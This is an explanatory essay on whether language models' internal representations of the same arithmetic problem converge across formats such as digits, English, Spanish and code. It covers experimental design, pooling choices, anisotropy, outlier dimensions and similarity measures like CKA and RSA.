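# Do a language model's internal representations of the same computation converge across prompt variants?

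## The question and the background it needs

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. People can give it the same problem in many forms, called prompt variants. For example, the sum of 44 and 22 can be written in digits as "44 + 22 =", in English as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals", in Spanish as "cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a", or in Python as the unfinished line `assert 44 + 22 ==`. A format is a family of variants with one surface form, such as digits or Spanish words, and a template is a particular wording within a format. "The sum of forty-four and twenty-two is" would be a second template in the English format. A person who knows the languages does the same sum each time, and the question is whether the model does too. Researchers can investigate this because they can record every number the model computes while producing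 "66" and compare the numbers between variants.

The models' answers give some reason to doubt that they compute the same way in every format. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 2,000 additions and subtractions to 13 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The median model got 87.4% right in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. Many of the problems were harder than 44 + 22 (up to three numbers of up to three digits), and the models saw only one worked example before each, but every model did best in digits. However, a low score in Spanish could mean either that the model uses another method there or that it misreads the numbers and then uses the same method.

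### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks. The split depends heavily on the prompt's format. The Llama-3 models, for example, have a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, which is why Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) used them in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* In these models, "44" is one token, while "cuarenta y cuatro" takes at least three. Variants of one problem therefore differ in length and share few tokens, so researchers can't simply match them position by position.

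The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It adds something to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, write the residual stream at a position as a plain sum,

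$$x = \sum_i o_i,$$

where each $o_i$ is the output of one earlier component and the token's starting vector counts as one of the terms. This additive structure is what makes many later experiments possible: a researcher can take out or swap one component's contribution and leave the others in place.

Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads, the first kind, are the only components that move information between positions. A head scores the current position and the earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current position's residual stream. For "44 + 22 =", the heads have to bring information about both numbers and the plus sign to the end of the prompt.

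The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Some details aside, neuron $i$ compares the incoming vector $x$ with a fixed vector $k_i$ and produces a single number,

$$h_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The neuron then adds $h_i$ times a second fixed vector, $v_i$, to the residual stream. A neuron might respond strongly when the result of a sum lies in a certain range, say, and push up the scores of the numbers in that range. The word activation covers both cases: the one number that a neuron produces, and the 4,096 numbers of the residual stream, at a given layer and position.

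Information in these models flows only forward through the text, so only the last token's position, called the final position, can draw on the whole prompt. The model also predicts the first token of its answer from there. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns the scores into probabilities. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, read activations at the final position for these reasons, following earlier studies. A drawback is that the model may have to prepare different tokens at that position even if it did the same sum in both cases, as when the English prompt calls for "sixty-six" and the digit prompt for "66".

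An experiment might use 200 two-digit additions and subtractions, each in four formats (digits, English, Spanish and code) with five templates per format, for a total of 4,000 prompts. Recording one residual-stream vector per layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the final position of each prompt would yield 128,000 vectors.

### Four claims about sameness

"The model does the same thing each time" can stand for at least four claims, and people often run them together.

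The weakest kind of similarity is functional similarity, which means that the model gives the same answer, 66 or the equivalent word, in every format. This is little evidence of similar internal computation, because many procedures lead to 66. A model could have memorised the sum, or it could add the tens and units separately, or it could combine a rough estimate of the size with the exact last digit.

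A different claim is that the activations are similar across prompts, which researchers call representational similarity. The claim is definite only once they specify a similarity measure, a layer and a token position. Similar activations don't necessarily mean the model is doing the same computation. For example, "44 + 22 =" and "44 - 22 =" could well produce similar vectors through much of the network because they contain the same two numbers, but the model has to add in one case and subtract in the other.

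Another possible claim is that the model uses the same components for both prompts. A circuit is a set of components that together cause a behaviour, so this claim means that the circuits for the sum in digits and the sum in Spanish contain the same heads and neurons. To show this, researchers have to establish that the components affect the answer, usually by changing them and observing the output. The two prompts share a computation when the same components also play the same causal role in producing the answer.

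The most ambitious claim is that the model carries out the same algorithm, meaning the same sequence of steps on the same intermediate quantities. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they can measure whether two formats engage the same units, but cannot infer from this what the units compute. They borrow the distinction from David Marr, a vision scientist who separated the procedure a system carries out from the parts that implement it.

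Comparing only the components of two circuits can miss differences in the algorithms they carry out. Franco and colleagues traced how models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Across four languages, the circuits reused many of the same components. But the signals that caused the attention heads to attend where they did, which are the contents of small parts of the residual stream, were often specific to one language.

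There is also evidence that activations carry some trace of the solution method, separate from the wording. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) clusters the activations of eight models on mathematics problems, then changes the prompts in two ways. Asking for a different solution approach moved the activations to another cluster in 60 to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Paraphrasing the prompt left them in the same cluster in 70 to 84% of cases for seven of the models, but in only 48% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a new approach moved 64% of the activations and a paraphrase moved 28%. Both changes bring new words into the prompt, so wording alone does not explain the gap well. But 28% is a lot of movement for a rewording that should make no difference, and a cluster of activations falls well short of describing an algorithm.

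In the strict sense, variants of a problem converge if their activations, which start out different because their tokens differ, become more similar from layer to layer. In a looser sense, they converge if the model processes the different wordings with the same components, or circuit. Matching outputs don't count as convergence in either sense. Convergence also isn't the same as a shared algorithm, although people often want to infer one from it.

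Two results from 2026 show why the question is open. In *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier*, Yang, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same logic-circuit problems in 15 formats and found that the final-layer activations formed 15 separate clusters, one per format. Naganna and colleagues found that three Llama-3 models rely on a small set of shared neurons for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python code.

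The two results can both be true if one is read as a claim about activations and the other as a claim about components. A small group of neurons could perform the same computation in every format while most of the residual stream reflects the format. The results conflict only when both are read as claims about "convergence" in general. The studies also used different models and tasks, and Yang and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a prompt, whereas Naganna and colleagues looked at the final position.

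### What depends on the answer

Researchers use activations to monitor and control models, and they usually develop their tools on one set of prompts. If the model's internal representations change with the wording, a tool may fail on rewordings of those prompts.

One such tool is the probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and estimates some property, such as whether a statement is true. A linear probe amounts to a direction in the space of activations. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles. When tested on statements with the question, the probes trained on bare statements lost some accuracy on arithmetic and failed sharply at particular layers on some of the factual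 tasks. But probes trained with differently worded instructions pointed in much the same direction. In these experiments, whether the prompt asked for a judgement seems to have mattered more than how it asked. The prompts with and without the question also ended in different tokens, a colon and a full stop, but the results held when the researchers used a full stop in both.

Other probes have done much worse. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) derived an "honesty direction" from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored it by AUC, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. On the original wording the AUC was at least 0.9997, but on paraphrases of held-out questions it was between 0.52 and 0.59 for all five model architectures. Swapping individual words lowered the AUC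 about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. That is a little odd if the amount of rewording is what matters, so the direction may have depended on some narrower feature of the original questions.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to tell deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning apart, which they did with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed the effects of the data source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They conclude that the probes had detected format. The design alone does not fully support that conclusion, because each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so removing the effects of the source also removes any real difference between the kinds. It does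 show that the perfect score was not evidence of distinct kinds of reasoning. Changing the activations along the relevant directions also gave no sign of a functional link between those directions and reasoning.

The same problem arises with steering vectors, which are fixed vectors that researchers add to the residual stream while the model runs to make some behaviour more or less likely. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt and tested them on 36 datasets with Llama 2-7B-Chat. The vectors pointed in different directions, but they worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. A difference in direction therefore doesn't show that a vector built from one wording is useless. But it may not work with other prompts, since Braun also cites earlier work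 in which steering vectors worked poorly when the prompts changed.

Researchers who trace a circuit from one prompt template risk believing that they have explained the whole task. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2's circuits for the Mary-and-John sentences depended strongly on the order of the names, while those of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, responded to smaller changes of wording. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), which groups prompts by their circuits, puts the two name orders together in both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a Llama model, and mostly separates sentences in the passive. In the Llama model, arithmetic prompts with "how much is" formed their own cluster, while two other phrasings of the same sums shared clusters, so a circuit traced from either of those two may not be the one that handles "how much is". Replacing commas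 with full stops in the prompts for another task had no visible effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where every cluster contained both versions in equal numbers.

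## Choosing the prompts and the activations to compare

Two prompts that pose the same problem are guaranteed to share only an input-output function, such as the rule that maps 44, 22 and "plus" to 66. Experimenters control only the prompts, so they can't guarantee that the model forms the same intermediate values for both prompts, let alone that it follows the same algorithm. The correct answer to "cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a" is sixty-six, but no wording forces the model to add the tens first and form 60 as an intermediate value.

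Even keeping the input-output function the same across prompt variants takes some care. Seven divided by two is 3.5 in ordinary notation but 3 under Python's whole-number division, so Naganna and colleagues applied Python's rule in all three of their formats. Addition and subtraction don't have this problem. Variants of ordinary sentences match less exactly. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) had ChatGPT write paraphrases, and "The rules must be followed with care" means only roughly the same as "We must carefully observe the rules".

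### Kinds of variant

Paraphrases, like the templates within a format, change the words around the numbers but not the numbers themselves. Changing the notation from "44" to "forty-four" also changes how the number is written, so the model may have to assemble it from several tokens before using it. Changing the language can have the same effect and can also change the order of the number's parts. For example, the German "vierundvierzig" (four-and-forty) puts the units first.

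Writing a problem as code keeps the digits but puts very different text around them, which can change accuracy considerably. Naganna and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B solved 73.3% of their multiplication problems in Python and only 21.0% in plain symbols.

Changes of spacing, such as "44+22=" for "44 + 22 =", alter the tokens but not the meaning, so they provide a useful baseline for how far activations move when nothing of substance has changed. But small changes to the token sequence can have large effects. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that in Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models, certain extremely large activations appeared only when the beginning-of-sequence token was present. This token is a marker with no text of its own that usually opens a prompt. Experimenters should therefore include it in every variant or in none.

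### A crossed table and its control pairs

The running example crosses problems with formats, so that every problem appears in every format and in each of that format's five templates. That avoids the flaw in Sahoo and colleagues' design, in which each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark. One way to build the 200 problems is in 50 blocks of four, with one template per format shown here:

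| Problem | Digits | English | Spanish | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 + 22 (66) | 44 + 22 = | forty-four plus twenty-two equals | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a | `assert 44 + 22 ==` |
| 91 − 25 (66) | 91 - 25 = | ninety-one minus twenty-five equals | noventa y uno menos veinticinco es igual a | `assert 91 - 25 ==` |
| 44 − 22 (22) | 44 - 22 = | forty-four minus twenty-two equals | cuarenta y cuatro menos veintidós es igual a | `assert 44 - 22 ==` |
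| 10 + 12 (22) | 10 + 12 = | ten plus twelve equals | diez más doce es igual a | `assert 10 + 12 ==` |

In each block, the model must both add and subtract one pair of numbers, and each answer occurs once as a sum and once as a difference. Additions and subtractions therefore have the same answers overall, so the size of an answer doesn't indicate which operation produced it.

The table supplies the pairs of prompts to compare. The scores below are invented for illustration, on a scale where 1 means identical activations.

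| Pair | Example | What the two prompts share | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem, two formats | 44 + 22 in digits and in Spanish | numbers, operation and answer | 0.93 |
| Same answer, other operation | 44 + 22 in digits, 91 − 25 in Spanish | the answer | 0.86 |
| Same operands, other operation | 44 + 22 in digits, 44 − 22 in Spanish | the two numbers | 0.88 |
| Unrelated problems, one format | 44 + 22 and 73 − 31, both in digits | the format | 0.95 |
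| Unrelated problems, two formats | 44 + 22 in digits, 73 − 31 in Spanish | only what all the prompts share | 0.80 |

The similarity of 0.93 between the same problem in two formats could have several causes. The same-answer pair tests whether the answer alone explains it. If 44 + 22 in digits were just as similar to 91 − 25 in Spanish, the score would show only that the model was about to produce 66 both times. This risk is greatest in the last layers. The same-operands pair tests whether the activations only record which numbers are in the prompt. De Varda and colleagues also paired every problem with one that had the same operands but flipped signs, though they used these pairs to find influential neurons.

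Comparing unrelated problems in the same format shows how much similarity comes from the format. Here they score 0.95, higher than the same problem in two formats, so the format would affect similarity more than the problem does. Part of that effect could be a constant difference between formats, which researchers can subtract. *Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) used a strict version of this control for a different kind of text. It compared paraphrases of a long document describing an AI agent with documents that described other agents but kept the same eleven section headings and command vocabulary. The paraphrases were still closer to one another than to the documents about other agents.

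A score that beats each control separately may still reflect only the combined effect of shared operands and a shared answer. In the invented scores, a shared answer adds 0.06 to the baseline of 0.80, and shared operands add 0.08. If a model's representations had only the operands and the answer in common across formats, the same problem might score about 0.94, so the observed 0.93 would not be evidence that they share anything else. The effects may not add exactly, but their sum is a better threshold than either control alone. The table also includes pairs of additions with different operands and answers, which show how much the operation itself contributes.

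### Keeping only the problems the model gets right

Naganna and colleagues kept only problems that the model answered correctly, with 200 for each operation and format except division, which had fewer distinct answers to draw on. This choice makes sense for their aim of isolating the circuits behind successful computation. If a model answers 58 to the Spanish version of 44 + 22, we learn little about how it adds correctly from a low similarity to the digit version.

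But keeping only correct answers removes the failures, where representations might not converge. De Varda and colleagues kept the wrong answers too, and their results suggest that convergence is weaker there. They scored how strongly each problem engaged the neurons that mattered most for arithmetic in digits. 12 of the 13 models were significantly more likely to answer an English problem correctly when its score was higher, with a median correlation of 0.38. A sample of correct answers will therefore tend to overstate how similarly a model processes the formats.

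The choice of problems also affects which neurons researchers find. In Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues located the digit neurons separately on 1,600 problems the model had solved and on 400 it had not. Engagement of the neurons found on solved problems correlated with accuracy at 0.38 in English, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.38 in Italian. For the neurons found on unsolved problems, the correlations were -0.05, 0.11 and 0.10. The smaller sample of unsolved problems may explain some of the gap.

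Filtering also shrinks the sample. A model with the median Spanish accuracy in de Varda and colleagues' study would solve about 36 of 200 problems in Spanish, so at most about 36 could be correct in every format, and they would probably be the easy ones. The running example's problems are simpler than theirs, so the loss should be smaller. Researchers can avoid most of the loss by filtering each format separately, but then the formats contain different problems and the design is no longer crossed.

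It seems better to record activations for all 4,000 prompts and report the scores separately for problems the model solves in both formats, in only one, and in neither. A difference between the groups would be informative, and readers could still look at the correct answers alone.

### The final position or an average over tokens

Direct evidence from arithmetic supports comparing activations at the final token position. Naganna and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the answer from the residual stream at every layer and position, and the answer first became reliably readable at the final position. In Llama-3-8B, the probes passed 50% accuracy at layer 19 whether the prompt used symbols, a word problem or code.

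However, training shapes the vector at that position to predict the next token. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) argues that this pulls the vectors towards the next token and away from the meaning of the whole text. Its example is a pair of sentences, one about a merger and one about a patient, that both end in "done". Just before that word, the two sentences allow much the same continuations. In the running example, the next token is the answer or the start of it, so the final position is still a sensible place to look, but the same-answer control is indispensable.

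The usual alternative is mean pooling, which averages the vectors $h_t$ at all $T$ positions of the prompt:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t.$$

For whole sentences, averaging activations over many tokens often works better than using the last token alone. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, compared English sentences with their Italian translations in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They measured how well the closeness of sentences' activations in one language predicted the closeness of their translations' activations. The last token did worst and averages over many tokens did best, so they conclude that the meaning of a sentence is spread over its tokens.

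In Vasilenko's experiment, whether paraphrases appeared to converge depended on whether the activations were mean-pooled or taken from the last token. With mean pooling at layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average distance between versions of the same document was 0.0106, compared with 0.0260 to documents about other agents. At the last token, the two distances were 0.234 and 0.238, and the difference was not significant at any layer. This is one independent researcher's study of seven paraphrases, with documents of around 1,500 tokens, so the results may not apply to a five-token sum.

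Studies of probes don't settle how to pool activations across tokens either. Max pooling keeps each coordinate's largest value in the text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that max pooling was worse than the last token in every comparison. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token was best for detecting environmental content, and max pooling was best for social and governance content. *PoolBench* (2026) evaluates 19 pooling methods, including averages over content words only and averages weighted by attention.

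Mean pooling is a problem for comparing formats, though, because it mixes in the wording of each prompt. The vector at "44" mostly reflects that token and the ones before it, and can't depend on the later "22" or on the answer. If the digit prompt had five tokens and the Spanish one twelve, for example, the final position would make up a fifth of the digit average and a twelfth of the Spanish one, even though it is the only position that can draw on the whole problem. The digit and code versions of 44 + 22 also share the tokens for both numbers, so their averages would be fairly similar even if the model never added them.

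Averaging activations over tokens removes some of a sentence's grammatical form but preserves much of it. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) paired about 2,000 sentences with "syntax twins", which have the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". On a scale where randomly paired sentences score 0, the twins' averaged activations scored above 0.4 at every depth of DeepSeek-V3. Concatenating the vectors of the last six tokens, which keeps their order, gave scores above 0.7.

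Wording also affects the activations at the final position. All digit prompts in the first template end in "=", and this shared token makes the activations for unrelated problems more alike. The 2025 study of translations excluded the last two tokens of every sentence because they were always punctuation. Excluding them isn't possible when the final position is what is being studied, so the five templates should end in different tokens where the format allows it.

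### Which component, and which positions match

The residual stream is the obvious first choice because it contains everything that later layers can use. But it sums the outputs of all the layers so far, so two formats can look different after layer 20 because of something written at layer 3, even if layer 20 did the same thing for both. The output of a single layer's MLP or attention heads is more specific. Both arithmetic studies looked for their circuits among MLP neurons at the final position, and Naganna and colleagues considered only those from layer 16 onwards. However, a single component may agree perfectly between formats while contributing almost nothing to the answer, and a search through thousands of components will turn up some agreement by chance.

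Researchers who compare activations at more than the final position have to decide which tokens correspond. Naganna and colleagues counted positions backwards from the last token when they averaged activations over prompts of different lengths. This works best when prompts end similarly. Two tokens before the end, "44 + 22 =" is still in the middle of the sum, whereas the Spanish prompt is already at "es igual a". De Varda and colleagues dropped problems whose sign-flipped version had a different number of tokens. That is reasonable within a format, but it would discard nearly every problem in a comparison of digits with Spanish.

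Matching by meaning is more promising. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) studied single words in eight models and averaged over a word's pieces when the tokenizer had split it. The same approach would compare "44" with the average over "cuarenta y cuatro". However, the vector at "cuarenta" can't reflect the "cuatro" that follows, so the last token of the phrase may be a fairer match. Both comparisons concern how the model reads the numbers, before it computes the sum.

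### When all activations point roughly one way

Researchers most often compare two activations $x$ and $y$ by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. One would expect unrelated prompts to score near 0. In language models they often score close to 1, because the activations occupy a narrow cone. This is called anisotropy.

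Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the average cosine between random pairs of activations in 21 models, using sentences in ten languages. At the layers where languages seemed to share the most, the average was between 0.86 and 0.99, and it was 0.99 in Qwen3-8B.

A direction shared by all activations is enough to produce such figures. Suppose that every activation is the sum of one common vector of length 10 and an individual part of length 1, and that the individual parts of unrelated prompts are at right angles to each other and to the common vector. The cosine between two unrelated prompts is then $100/101 \approx 0.99$. If the individual parts were identical, it would be 1, so the whole difference between unrelated and identical activations is about 0.01. A cosine similarity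 of 0.99 between the digit and Spanish prompts would therefore not show that they are more alike than unrelated prompts. Vasilenko's distances at layer 8 fall in a similarly narrow range. Converted to cosines, they are 0.989 for versions of the same document and 0.974 for documents about different agents.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two checks for anisotropy at each layer. One is the average cosine over 10,000 random pairs. The other, the mean-norm ratio, divides the length of the average activation by the average length of the activations:

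$$\mathrm{MNR} = \frac{\left\lVert \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} h_i \right\rVert}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} \lVert h_i \rVert}.$$

The ratio is near 0 if the activations point in all directions, because they cancel, and near 1 if they all point the same way. When all activations have the same length, the expected cosine between random pairs is the square of this ratio, so the two checks differ only to the extent that lengths vary. Researchers can correct for the common direction by subtracting an average activation before comparing activations, as Schiekiera and colleagues did at every layer.

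Anisotropy can also hide differences. In Qwen3-8B, Holmström and colleagues found that two directions accounted for 98% of the variance at the layer where the languages seemed to share the most. At such layers, probes restricted to these two directions identified a text's language no better than chance, while probes using only the remaining directions, which held 2% of the variance, were right 96 to 99% of the time. A measure dominated by the high-variance directions would therefore have missed the difference between languages, even though the activations still encoded it.

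Anisotropy is not necessarily a defect in the models. In the same study, the two model families that transferred skills best between languages were also the most anisotropic. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) suggests that anisotropy may reflect a reduction to fewer dimensions that helps models generalize.

### Outlier dimensions

Sometimes a handful of coordinates cause most of the problem. Take two short vectors, invented for illustration:

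$$x = (100,\ 3,\ -1,\ 2), \qquad y = (100,\ -2,\ 3,\ 1).$$

The two vectors have a cosine of $9993/10014 \approx 0.998$ because they share a large first coordinate. Their other values all differ, and without the first coordinate, the cosine is $-7/14 = -0.5$.

The effect also occurs in realistic dimensions. If 4,095 coordinates have a typical size of 1 and vary independently between prompts, and one coordinate is always 200, the cosine between unrelated prompts is about $40{,}000/44{,}095 \approx 0.91$. Subtracting the average removes the constant coordinate, but it helps less if that coordinate swings by 50 in either direction from prompt to prompt. Two unrelated prompts for which it swings the same way would still have a cosine of about 0.38.

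In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found such coordinates in the current models Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. They are fixed dimensions with persistently large values across most tokens. The dimensions differ between models, such as dimension 1423 in Qwen3-235B-A22B and dimension 1572 in Qwen3-Next.

Massive activations, a related phenomenon, affect only a few tokens, often the first. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, two coordinates of the first token's activation vector exceed 1,000. In an average over a five-token prompt that includes such a token, a value of 1,000 contributes 200. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the vectors at these tokens are nearly constant, so they add almost the same thing to every prompt's average.

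Massive activations also appear only in some layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they emerge within one layer, and Sun and colleagues found that late layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, they arise at layer 7 of 36 and disappear in the last two layers. The raw cosine between averaged activations could therefore fall in those last layers even if the model processes the problem in the same way. Leaving the first token out of the average removes much of this effect.

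The outlier dimensions that affect most tokens are harder to avoid, because they are present at the final position too. Cosine similarity probably also gives them too much weight. Before an attention or MLP block uses the residual stream, the model divides the vector by its size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Qiu and colleagues found that the weights on outlier dimensions are far below average, for example 0.006 against 1. A coordinate of 200 then counts as 1.2, about the same as its neighbours, and the cosine between unrelated prompts in the illustration above falls from 0.91 to practically zero. The outliers do have a function, since a large value makes the vector longer, and dividing by that length shrinks all the other coordinates. When Qiu and colleagues capped activations at 100 or less while training a standard model, the training diverged.

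One remedy is to apply the next block's learned weights before comparing activations. Another is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) credits this method to Timkey and van Schijndel, who in 2021 called the coordinates that cause the problem "rogue dimensions". Standardizing gives every coordinate equal weight, including thousands that may be mostly noise, so it can overcorrect. A quick check for the running example is to compute the scores with and without the few largest coordinates. If the ranking of the five kinds of pair changes, the result depends on those coordinates.

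## Choosing a measure of similarity

Every similarity measure ignores some differences between activations and counts others, so two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. In the running example, researchers could stack the 200 digit activations at one layer into a matrix $X$, with one row per problem and 4,096 columns. They would build a matrix $Y$ the same way from the Spanish activations, with the problems in the same order. A measure turns $X$ and $Y$ into a score.

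### Five measures and what they ignore

Cosine similarity compares one pair of activations at a time, and researchers usually average it over the matched pairs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(x_i, y_i).$$

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors. Rotating one format's activations changes the score, and so does adding the same vector to all of them.

The other four measures compare how each format arranges the problems relative to one another. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, starts by subtracting each format's average activation from its rows, which gives $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. The linear version is

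$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert \tilde Y^{\top}\tilde X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \tilde X^{\top}\tilde X\rVert_F\,\lVert \tilde Y^{\top}\tilde Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent recipe is to make a 200-by-200 table of dot products between the centred activations in each format, and then take the cosine between the two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1. It ignores constant shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale, but stretching some directions more than others does change it.

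CKA gives a lot of weight to the directions with the most variance. Suppose the two formats agree perfectly on one direction with a variance of 100, and each also has 50 directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other format. A third of the variance in each format then has no counterpart in the other, yet CKA is $10{,}000/10{,}050 \approx 0.995$. This matters in language models, where a couple of directions can hold nearly all the variance.

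Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, uses distances. For each format, researchers compute the distance between every two problems,

$$D^X_{ij}=\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert,$$

which gives 19,900 distances for 200 problems. The score is the rank correlation between the two formats' lists of distances. RSA ignores everything that CKA ignores, as well as any other change that keeps the distances in the same order. If researchers use one minus the cosine as the distance, though, a constant shift does affect the result. RSA can also compare activations with a hypothesis. A table of the differences between the problems' answers, for example, would test whether a format arranges the problems by answer.

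Procrustes distance measures how closely one set of points fits the other after the best possible rotation or reflection:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert \hat X Q-\hat Y\rVert_F,$$

where $\hat X$ and $\hat Y$ are the centred matrices scaled to have a norm of 1. The best $Q$ is $UV^{\top}$, where $U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition of $\hat X^{\top}\hat Y$, and

$$d^2=2-2\sum_j\sigma_j,$$

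where the $\sigma_j$ are the singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. The distance ignores the same transformations as CKA, but it is less dominated by large directions. In the illustration above, $1-d^2/2$ is 0.67, which is exactly the share of variance that the formats have in common. It also yields the rotation itself, which researchers can inspect.

Nearest-neighbour overlap asks whether each problem has the same close neighbours in both formats. If $A_i$ is the set of the $k$ problems closest to problem $i$ in the first format, and $B_i$ is the corresponding set in the second, the score is

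$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i}\lvert A_i\cap B_i\rvert.$$

This measure is unaffected by any transformation that keeps the same neighbours, including a moderate bending of the space. It also doesn't capture how the large groups of problems are positioned relative to one another, and the result can depend on the choice of $k$.

### Format offsets and centring

An invented example with three problems and two coordinates per activation shows how far the measures can disagree. Format B adds (10, 10) to every activation in format A. Of the other two columns, one shows A rotated by 90 degrees, and the other shows A's three points assigned to the wrong problems.

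| Problem | Format A | Format B | A rotated | A reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (11, 10) | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (10, 11) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (9, 9) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |

Comparing each of them with format A gives these scores:

| Measure | Format B | A rotated | A reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average raw cosine | 0.16 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Average cosine after centring | 1 | 0 | −0.47 |
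| CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| RSA | 1 | 1 | −0.50 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is identical) | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

The raw cosines between the matched problems in A and B are 0.74, 0.74 and −1, so by this measure the third problem's two representations are as different as possible. Format also accounts for 97.4% of the variance. The squared distances of the six points from their common average add up to 308, and 300 of that comes from the difference between the two formats' averages. But the difference between A and B is the same for every problem. This difference between the two formats' average activations is called the format offset.

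Centring removes the offset. If $x_{fp}$ is the activation for problem $p$ in format $f$, the centred activation is

$$\tilde x_{fp}=x_{fp}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}x_{fq}.$$

After centring, A and B are identical. Subtracting a single average over all the prompts would not make them identical. It would move the centre to (5, 5), leave the formats on opposite sides of it, and change the three cosines to −0.98, −0.98 and −1.

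Centring works only if every format contains the same problems. If researchers kept 150 problems in digits and 40 different, easier problems in Spanish, the two averages would differ partly because the problems differ, and subtracting them would distort the comparison. Templates can have offsets too, because they end in different tokens. Researchers can centre each template separately, or first average each problem's activations over the five templates.

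The offset may still affect the model's computation. Suppose a neuron in the next layer takes the dot product of its input with $k=(1,0)$ and outputs zero when the result is negative. In format A it outputs 1, 0 and 0 for the three problems, so it picks out problem 1. In format B it outputs 11, 10 and 9 and barely distinguishes them. A neuron with $k=(1,-1)$ outputs 1, 0 and 0 in both formats because its vector is perpendicular to the offset. With a large offset, dividing the residual stream by its size also shrinks the differences between problems. A high score after centring therefore means the formats arrange the problems alike, but the next layer may still process the two formats differently.

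### Both prompts share the model's coordinates

Researchers developed CKA and RSA largely to compare systems that don't share coordinates, such as two separately trained networks, or a network and a brain. The tenth neuron in one network has no special relation to the tenth neuron in another, so a measure for comparing them should ignore rotation.

When both prompts go to the same model, however, the next layer applies the same weights to the digit activations as to the Spanish ones, so rotating the activations can change that layer's output. If format A's activations are rotated by 90 degrees, every matched cosine is 0, but CKA is 1, its maximum. The neuron with $k=(1,0)$ responds only to problem 1 before the rotation and only to problem 3 after it, a difference that CKA does not detect.

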